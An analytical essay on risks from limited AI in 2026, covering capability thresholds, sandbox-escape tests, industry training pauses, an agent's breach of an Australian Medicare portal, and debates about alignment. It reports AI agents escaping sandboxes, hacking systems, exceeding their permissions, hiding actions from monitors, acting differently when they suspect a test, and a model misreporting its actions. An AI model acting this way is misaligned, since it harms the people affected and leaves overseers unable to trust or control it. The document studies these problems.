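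Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same verdict. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Anthropic argues that these weaknesses limit how well the model can replace scarce experts. That makes sense for a user with no expertise, but it is less reassuring when the user is a moderately skilled scientist, who can spot the model's mistakes and might do things with its help that neither could do alone.

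These thresholds are useful because they apply to a model's strongest abilities, which an overall score can hide. But the companies also choose the thresholds, run many of the tests and decide what the results mean. *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (Csernatoni, 2026) argues that the companies retain considerable power to define the risks and the terms of their own scrutiny. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records changes to the company's thresholds for both novel weapons and the automation of AI research. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but revisions make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the danger has changed or only the company's definition of it.

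The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a more basic complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he called the policy behind these thresholds "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. If he is right, a model could reach a threshold and Anthropic would not be obliged to do anything. The extra safeguards on Opus 5.5 show that Anthropic does act on its thresholds, but they don't show that it would still do so if it had to give up much more.

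### Dangers that fall between the thresholds

Separate thresholds work badly for combinations of middling abilities. Suppose a plan has five independent steps, each in a different field, and developers sound the alarm when a model succeeds at least 90% of the time in any field. One model succeeds 95% of the time in one field and 5% in the other four. It sets off the alarm, but its chance of completing the plan is less than one in 100,000. Another model succeeds 70% of the time in all five fields. It sets off no alarm, and its chance is about 17%. (These figures are invented, and few real plans divide so neatly.)

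A developer could reduce this problem by testing whole plans as well as separate skills. The simulated company networks described earlier make this possible for computer attacks, but a plan that combined hacking, persuasion and laboratory work would be much harder to test safely.

Groups of models create a similar gap. Antena 3's *Coșmarul AI-ului scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian report based on interviews by Politico, quotes Russell as most worried that a thousand communicating agents in July did things no single agent could have done. The experts in the report want developers to test agents in large groups instead of one by one. Such tests are becoming more urgent because groups of this size are now part of commercial products. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, to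 coordinate more than 1,000 agents at once.

Tests of a model's abilities also don't measure how much people depend on it. A mediocre program that ran most of a country's electricity grid would fall far below any threshold for hacking or biology, yet shutting it down could be very disruptive. To notice this danger, governments would have to track where organisations use AI and whether they could still work without it.

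Even within a single field, the tests may be too easy for the best models. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. It said in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit. METR's tasks can therefore show that such a model can handle tasks that take a person about two working days, but not whether it could handle ones that take two months, which matters much more for a long plan against human opposition.

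Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, raised the same problem with Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5. He objected in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests were "fully saturated", meaning that models already scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. He thought Anthropic was relying on general impressions instead. Impressions can be informative when they come from people who work with a model every day, but outsiders can't easily check them.

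Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment). Most of the tasks could not be completed without escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

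This looks like a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Suppose a model suspects a test in 85% of scenarios, and breaks out 1% of the time when it is suspicious and 15% of the time when it isn't. Its overall rate would be 3.1%, but its rate in real work could be 15% if it isn't suspicious there. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 follows this pattern, but the published rate alone could not rule it out. Anthropic accepts that the suspicion makes the models' real-world behaviour harder to predict.

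Anthropic therefore also uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testers and research into the models' inner workings. Even so, the limitations listed in its August risk report include that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Critch and Krueger give similar reasons for expecting unrecognised prepotence.

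### The pauses of 2026

When the companies noticed danger in 2026, they sometimes stopped work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. Help Net Security reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays.

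OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. They found unknown software flaws, escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could exploit one with some effort.

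Outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research, however, reported on October 22 that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified this.

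Anthropic also held back some work. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a further delay, which chief executive Dario Amodei announced on November 30. The company moved the start of pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January because it first wanted better protection for its models and higher standards of alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and the delay could last longer.

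These pauses are good evidence that people can still physically stop the training of the strongest models, and that companies will accept some disadvantage to do it. They are much weaker evidence about whether rivals could agree on a long stop. Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* describes a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,000 researchers and executives asked the US government to help coordinate a slowdown. Its explanation is that no company can pause alone without falling behind. Anthropic's delay is some evidence against this, and its share price rose 8% on the news. But six weeks is a short time, and an Anthropic manager had told reporters earlier in November that "pacing is not like pausing".

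Governments also have an interest in staying ahead. OpenAI said in September that more pauses might follow, while President Trump told reporters that people who wanted restraint were trying to halt American progress because the country was ahead of China. But in June his government had restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because they could find and exploit software flaws. It lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added filters.

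None of these cases shows what people would do about an AI they had relied on for years. Fable was at most a few weeks old when the government restricted it, and a model still in training has no customers. Stopping an AI in 2026 was much less disruptive than it would be once hospitals and power companies had rebuilt their work around one.

### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI told one of its internal agents to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get private data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and messages released on November 23 to describe what happened next.

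| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| September 11 | Government staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
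| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. The company found the breach only by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The Australian government had not noticed it, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

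The breach did little harm. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Kwon described the hack as "not super-sophisticated". Once the government's security team had confirmed the flaw, it took the portal offline the same day. The case therefore suggests that people may not notice such a system, even when it isn't especially skilled or trying to avoid its developer's attention, but not that they would be unable to stop it. For comparison, a program that doubled its number of copies every week could go from one copy to about 6,000 in 88 days.

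Detection seems to have improved since then. Kwon told Australia's parliament in October that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this had let the company alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but the evidence is a single case and comes from the company responsible.

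People can also notice an incident without understanding it. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but it wasn't sure. If that suspicion is right, a safety measure caused a problem that its designers did not foresee.

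### Warning shots

The hopeful argument about warning shots is that weaker systems will come first and make visible mistakes, so people will learn from small disasters before they face a fatal one. This argument is more convincing for limited AI than for superintelligence, because a system with poor judgement is likely to reveal that it is dangerous.

Some events in 2026 fit the argument well. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot for itself and "for the world", according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. The attack led the company to search its old records, where it found the Medicare breach. Australia set up a taskforce, and its government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents and a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

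But a warning helps only if people notice it, take the right lesson from it and make a lasting change. If each step has an even chance, a single warning has a one in eight chance of leading to an adequate fix. Five independent warnings would have about a 49% chance of producing at least one such fix, and twenty about a 93% chance. The argument therefore depends heavily on how many small disasters come before a large one, which nobody knows. The warnings may also not be independent, since an organisation that ignored one may ignore the next for the same reason.

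People also disagree about what to learn from these incidents. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that calling agents "rogue" treats software as human and hides more important issues. Tom's Guide attributes the incidents to missing limits and badly specified tasks. Both have a point, because wrongly configured tests and impossible tasks did play a large part. But correcting one test may not prevent the next escape. OpenAI tightened its security in August, and a different configuration error still let a model reach the internet in September. The September incident was much smaller, which suggests that the company had learned something.

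People may also prepare only for the kind of disaster that has already happened. This year's incidents took place on computers, so companies improved their sandboxes and monitoring. Those measures would do little about a pathogen, or about companies that gradually hand their decisions to software. A gradual loss of control might never include an event that shocks people into acting. And if a model's abilities rose suddenly, which Anthropic considers possible in its risk report, its first serious failure could be a large one.

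Repeated alarms can also make people stop listening. Critch and Krueger warned in 2020 that too many unreasonable fears could make any discussion of extinction from AI seem inflammatory. They also worried that the subject could become partisan, as climate change has. There are already signs of this in the United States, where Trump rejects most limits on AI and observers expect the Democrats' victory in November's midterm elections to help the case for regulation. A party that takes up the issue may pass useful laws, but people who distrust that party could come to dismiss the next warning.

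## What alignment research can and cannot do about such systems

Noticing a dangerous AI in time is more useful if somebody knows how to build a safer one. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with the goals and values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The choice among these matters because an AI aligned to a fraudster would help him commit fraud, which an AI aligned to the public would refuse to do.

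The narrowest and most easily defined version of the alignment problem is making sure that an AI is trying to help its user, which the researcher Paul Christiano calls intent alignment. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he found this clear enough for one user and one system, but that people who talk about alignment with "human values" often mean quite different things. For example, some people would accept a 1% chance of dying to double their lifespan, and others would be horrified. An AI that made this choice for everyone would go against somebody's values whatever it chose.

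An AI that is trying to help a farmer can also ruin the crop by misreading the weather data. Alignment mainly changes what a system is trying to do, so a system with uneven abilities will still have many of the same weaknesses after it is aligned.

### One or many people, one or many systems

Critch and Krueger organise their research directions around delegation instead of alignment, because it is unclear what it would mean to align several systems with several people who disagree. They sort cases by how many people delegate a task and how many AI systems take it on. A company counts as one person if it is organised well enough to act as one. The examples in the table are invented.

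| Delegation | Example | New difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one system | A shopkeeper has a program order her stock | The program orders the wrong goods |
| One person, many systems | She adds a program for advertising | It promotes goods that the first program has stopped buying |
| Many people, one system | Three partners share the stock program | They disagree about what to sell |
| Many people, many systems | Every shop in the city uses such programs | The programs react to one another in ways no owner chose |

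Critch and Krueger think that successful delegation depends on three human abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is conveying to the system what it should do. Control is keeping or regaining command of the situation when the other two fail, for example by unplugging the machine. A chief executive likewise has to know what an employee can do, explain what she wants, and be able to cancel his building pass if he behaves erratically.

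Uneven abilities make an AI system especially hard to comprehend. The chief executive can judge an employee partly by imagining herself in his place, but this works badly with a machine. Critch and Krueger describe a 2017 experiment on a program that classified 86% of images correctly. Researchers could make it misclassify about 68% of the images by changing a single pixel in each, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 73%. Nobody would expect one changed pixel to fool a person who recognises horses. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the ARC-AGI-3 games surprised OpenAI's staff in a similar way.

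### A limited system with the wrong goal

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Critch and Krueger quote, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt because the factory fills his warehouses with bottles nobody will buy, and he finds out six months too late. The factory can ruin him without general intelligence, just by being good at making bottles.

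Alignment research is most directly useful in a case like this. A better instruction would tell the factory to make only what it can sell, better comprehension would let the owner foresee the problem, and better control would let him stop production at once. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a scoring program worked, also had the wrong goal. But they had recognised that the attack was outside their tasks, so clearer rules might not have been enough. Their training would also have had to make them follow the rules even when breaking them would raise their score.

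Giving an AI the right goal doesn't prevent mistakes that come from a lack of skill. Suppose an AI that runs a city's water supply has a 95% chance of having the right goal and, independently, a 90% chance of being competent enough to avoid a disaster. The chance that it fails in at least one of these ways is 14.5%. Perfect alignment would reduce that only to 10%, because the AI could still poison people by accident.

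A method that works on limited systems may also give people false confidence about stronger ones. Critch and Krueger give the example of switching off a malfunctioning machine. This is a good policy for a bottle factory, but it may be politically impossible for a system that distributes a country's food, and it may fail against a system that can plan ways to avoid being switched off.

### A faithful tool in hostile hands

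If the user is malicious, an AI that follows instructions perfectly is more dangerous than one that often misunderstands them. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a member of a doomsday cult who asks an AI to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Such people are rare, but the leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo were trying to bring about the apocalypse. By the mid-1990s the cult had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists. It made large amounts of the nerve agent sarin, and its attacks killed dozens of people.

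Developers address this by aligning the model to their own rules ahead of the user's wishes, so that it refuses. These refusals have to be very reliable. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time and the user can try a hundred independent versions of it, there is about a 63% chance that the model will answer at least one. A company can close the user's account after the first few attempts, but it can't do that once people have downloaded the model and run it themselves. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt found it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents.

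Nielsen thinks this weakness is hard to avoid because "understand the world as well as possible" is a clear target for an AI developer, while people have to keep negotiating which truths are too dangerous to reveal. He doubts that armed forces or many open-source groups would accept the limits used in consumer products. He seems right about armed forces, but refusals that stop the least skilled attackers still reduce the number of attacks.

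The hostile person may also be the developer. Critch and Krueger worry about developers who are malicious or indifferent to human survival, and also about those who would normally care about other people but are persuaded by a morally confused argument. They note that an AI might supply the argument. The AI would need great persuasive skill, but perhaps not much else. Good alignment methods don't help if the person in charge chooses not to use them, so protection against hostile users depends largely on measures outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and policing the people who place them.

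### Many faithful systems

Critch thinks existential risk is most likely to come from externalities, which are harms that one person's actions impose on others. Suppose 1,000 factory owners can each adopt a process that earns them $10 million and does $20 million of damage, spread evenly over all the owners. Each owner's share of the damage from his own factory is only $20,000, so an AI that faithfully serves him recommends the process. When all 1,000 owners adopt it, each gains $10 million and loses $20 million. Every AI has understood and obeyed its owner, and all it had to do was compare two numbers.

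Speed makes such interactions harder to manage. Critch and Krueger cite the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, which they attribute to competing firms' automated trading programs. According to Nielsen, it erased more than a trillion dollars in market value in 36 minutes. The programs could trade quickly but were far below human level at nearly everything else.

An optimist could argue that faithful AI systems would help their owners reach an agreement. In the factory example, a ban on the process would leave every owner $10 million better off than if all of them used it, and a good adviser would point this out. Critch and Krueger mention the Montreal Protocol as a case where countries did reach such an agreement. They signed this treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer in 1987, fourteen years after scientists discovered the harm. Critch and Krueger also mention the First World War,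 when leaders failed to keep up with what their weapons could do. They don't claim to know which precedent is the better guide, but recommend preparing early because preparation is useful in either case.

Critch is interested in designing AI systems that rivals can share or that can make peace with one another. For example, two companies' self-driving cars might each try to intimidate the other while changing lanes, which would serve each car's own passenger but put both passengers at risk. A national regulator could set one rule for all cars, but the world has no such regulator. Critch compares the technical side of the problem to Google Docs, where people rarely start editing wars because they can see one another's cursors. Features like this would make agreements easier to reach and check, but they would help less with gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence while the systems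 around them go on serving paying customers.

### Power that the tests did not measure

A developer could write a program that sells a farmer's wheat whenever the price falls by 5%, and test it on one farm, where it does exactly what the farmer wants. If most of the world's farmers then adopted it, they would all sell at once the next time the price fell by 5%, and the price would collapse. The program would be no cleverer than it was in the test and its instructions would be the same, but it would now have enough power to cause a food crisis.

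Unrecognised prepotence would be an extreme version of the same mistake. Alignment work done for a small system may not work for a powerful one, because the developers never asked what the goal would lead to on a global scale. A good goal might still help: if the program's instructions had included keeping the wheat market stable, and it could detect that other farms were using it, it might have held back. But somebody would have had to think of that while the program still looked harmless.

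Research on comprehension is therefore more useful here than better instructions. Critch and Krueger recommend work on systems that report their confidence accurately, so that about 90% of the statements they call 90% likely are true. People could then ask such a system how likely it is that a new AI is prepotent. That forecast would be hard to trust because confidence is normally checked against a track record. If a salesman says his investments have a 95% chance of doubling, for example, customers can count how many did. There are no past prepotent AIs to check a forecast against, and people might not survive the first wrong answer.

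Tools that explain a model's decisions have a similar problem. Critch and Krueger warn that training a system to give explanations people find convincing in effect trains it to deceive them whenever it has made a mistake. Better tools also let engineers build more complicated systems. If the tools stopped working just as those systems approached prepotence, people would be worse off than if they had never had them.

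### Whether solving alignment brings the danger closer

Critch and Krueger call alignment "the first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI safely into society. If people can't get one system to serve one person, they are very unlikely to get thousands of systems to serve thousands of people. Yet Critch told the Future of Life Institute that extra effort was needed more elsewhere, because companies would do this kind of alignment work anyway.

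He argues that a company can't sell a product that doesn't do what the customer wants, so it has to solve alignment for single systems to make money. His example is Netflix, which ran a public competition for better film recommendations. In his view, this was already an alignment problem, and Netflix didn't need to fear human extinction to work on it.

Solving alignment also makes AI ready to sell. Critch expects companies to release powerful systems as soon as they can make them reliably useful, and expects copies and competitors to follow soon after. Suppose researchers need ten years to learn how to manage many interacting systems. If aligning single systems takes twelve years, the research on interaction will be ready in time, but if it takes only seven, there will be three years when many powerful systems are in use and nobody knows how to manage them together.

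This is compatible with calling alignment a prerequisite, because people can have little reason to add to necessary work if others will do it anyway. Critch also accepts that work on single systems can be a building block, comparing it to studying clay before building a house out of it. He encourages people who find the work absorbing to do it, but he would direct anyone without a preference to problems involving many people and many systems.

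The commercial argument has two weaknesses. First, a company needs a product that satisfies customers in ordinary use, which is a lower standard than safety in rare and extreme situations. A fault that occurs once in a million tasks may never affect a particular customer, but it would occur a thousand times a day in a system that does a billion tasks daily. Second, some of the most worrying systems have no customers. Most of the agents in the July attack were copies of an internal research model, as was the agent that got out to a public chatbot during training on September 20. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

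### GPT-6.1 Astra and the automated researchers

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, which is a useful test of Critch's prediction. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests, and tended to exceed its permissions without checking back. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relays a New York Times report that the model fell short of safety standards.

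The decision supports Critch up to a point. OpenAI had designed the model to do complicated work with little supervision, and a model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is hard to sell for that purpose. But the company was applying its own standard, which is not especially strict in every respect. It had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and Mint notes that Britain's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Keeping a model from customers also does not correct its behaviour.

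OpenAI staff use the word "laziness" for a model's tendency to slack off when a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on this, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. According to Mint, the company had to choose between a more persistent model and one that stayed within its limits. A model's good behaviour can therefore be as uneven as its abilities, and training can improve one part of it while another gets worse.

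Some weaknesses in AI agents protect people. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were poor scientists because they gave up too early, but the same habit makes an agent less likely to keep looking for a way around a security barrier. Companies have strong reasons to remove this weakness. If they do so faster than they teach models to stay within their permissions, a limited AI could become much more dangerous without learning any new science.

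In a study from August 2026, automated researchers mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. If AI can do this routinely, developers could correct known faults much faster. However, a mitigated failure may only be rarer or milder, and the automated researchers were given their targets. Fixing known faults suits systems that are good at engineering but poor at judging what matters. Success at this task is weak evidence that such systems would discover a danger nobody had named, such as a harmless-looking program whose power comes from its millions of users. By Critch's reasoning, faster repairs would also lead developers to release systems earlier.

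### Nielsen's case against alignment as a goal

Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that alignment work may increase existential risk. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A deep understanding of nature gives people power to do both good and harm. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and also to nuclear weapons.
2. There may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill everyone or nearly everyone.
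3. Very powerful AI would make such a recipe easier to discover and to use.
4. Alignment makes powerful AI easier to develop commercially, so it arrives sooner.
5. Aligning some systems does not stop other people from building unrestricted ones.

Alignment research could therefore bring a catastrophe closer even if it fully succeeded. Nielsen accepts that the work reduces certain kinds of risk, but he argues that whether machines escape human control is secondary, because the power they provide is dangerous no matter who holds it.

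The second premise is the least certain. Nielsen suggests candidates for a recipe for ruin, such as engineered viruses and mirror bacteria, but he says nobody yet knows of one. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules, and immune systems might not recognise them. Nielsen also assumes a superintelligence that can act in the physical world. The argument partly applies to limited AI, because a tool that was superhuman only at biology might still find the recipe. But its users would have to do the laboratory work themselves, which gives other people more chances to stop them.

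Nielsen raises the best reply, that societies can control laboratory equipment, screen genetic sequences and respond to problems as they arise. He expects this to work well for a while, then fail if abilities improve too suddenly for institutions to adapt. His historical example is Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off.

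Another reply comes from comparing his argument with Critch's. If companies will solve alignment anyway, an additional researcher hardly changes when they solve it, so she does little to hasten the danger. She could bring the date forward by years only if companies were not about to solve the problem without her, and then her contribution to safety would also be large. Anyone who claims both that companies will do enough alignment research anyway and that more of it hastens the danger has to explain how much difference an additional researcher makes. The answer probably depends on the work, since teaching a model to follow instructions makes it easier to sell, while learning to detect hidden abilities might delay a sale.

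### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a stranger argument, which they offer partly as a puzzle. You are watching a rock climber who you are certain will fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk. The chalk would improve her grip but would not get her to the top, so it would only make her fall from higher up. You should therefore refuse. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

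1. A safety failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

We shouldn't provide safety measures, because delaying the first failure can make it deadlier. Suppose a failure in the first year would kill 10,000 people, and the toll doubles for each year the failure is delayed. Without safety measures, the first failure comes in the second year and kills 20,000 people. With them, it comes in the tenth year and kills about five million.

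The first premise is the easiest to attack. If the risk of failure stays at 10% a year, a failure is bound to happen eventually. But if it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of never having a failure is about 81%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. If the possible death toll doubles each year while the risk halves, the expected number of deaths each year hardly changes. They doubt that people can improve safety quickly enough for long, because every safeguard depends on fallible humans, and near-perfect safety, unlike destruction, requires precise control.

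For limited AI, the second premise deserves more scrutiny because it assumes that systems keep getting more powerful. If an AI's abilities stopped at a level where its worst failure would kill 20,000 people, delay would do no harm and would save lives in the meantime. The premise is also weaker for an AI that can already kill everybody, since more power can't make extinction more complete. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such an AI could do worse things than kill us. The argument is therefore strongest for systems like today's, which are limited but improving quickly.

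The kind of safety measure matters too. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because they help the climber go higher but also let her slow her fall. Several protections against limited AI work like handles. For example, if a power station keeps the equipment and staff to run by hand, a failure there does less harm, whether it happens this year or in ten years. If training a model to be polite and dependable merely encourages people to give it more responsibility, that training is more like chalk, which helps the climber go higher but does not slow her fall.

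Companies can learn how to make AI safer without an early disaster. Cappelen and colleagues suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for 10,000 deaths or more. None of the incidents of 2026 came close to that, but they still led companies to change their practices. Tests can also provide warnings without harming anyone, as when a model attacks a simulated company. This seems a much better way to learn than withholding protection and waiting for a disaster.

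### Aligning a prepotent system, or never building one

Some people hope that alignment research will make it safe to build a prepotent AI on purpose. They argue that humanity might destroy itself with its own weapons, and that a machine nobody could switch off would protect people permanently. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he knew many people who thought this and that the reasoning made sense to him. He rejected the plan because "if we aim and miss, we definitely, definitely die."

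People could not use control to make up for mistakes in understanding or instructing the guardian, so they would have to get both right before they started it. Their instructions would also have to remain suitable as people's values changed. Critch thinks prepotence and alignment may be incompatible, because people who value their autonomy may decide that a helper they can never stop is wrong in itself.

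An AI with uneven abilities would make an especially poor guardian. If it were excellent at defence but bad at understanding people, it might keep everyone safe and fed in conditions they hated, and nobody could correct it. People who want a guardian generally imagine a superintelligence, but a more limited system could become prepotent first.

The risk also grows with the number of groups that try. If ten laboratories are working on a guardian and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly convincing itself that its design is safe, there is about a 65% chance that at least one makes this mistake. Critch would prefer laboratories to share control of powerful systems. He imagines a committee on which one member would risk humanity's survival for a cure for ageing, and another would risk it for space travel. Neither thinks the other's project is worth the danger, so the committee waits until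 it can do both more safely.

Critch would prefer that nobody build prepotent AI, and he and Krueger ask why people shouldn't instead build highly beneficial AI that isn't prepotent. Few of the benefits people want from AI seem to require a machine that humanity could not collectively stop. Limited systems suit this approach well, since a company can build an AI that designs medicines without putting it in charge of the factories that make them.

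Abstaining, however, requires nearly everyone to cooperate and to recognise what they must not build. Supporters of a guardian can argue that no such agreement lasts forever. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody breaks it, it has an even chance of failing within about 69 years. A guardian with a 60% chance of working might then look like the better choice to anyone planning centuries ahead. But people who abstain can strengthen the agreement as they learn more, and if they decided they needed a guardian, they could build it after decades of additional research. In the meantime, alignment research would help them keep to the agreement. They would need comprehension to recognise a system that was becoming prepotent, and control to stop it while they still could.
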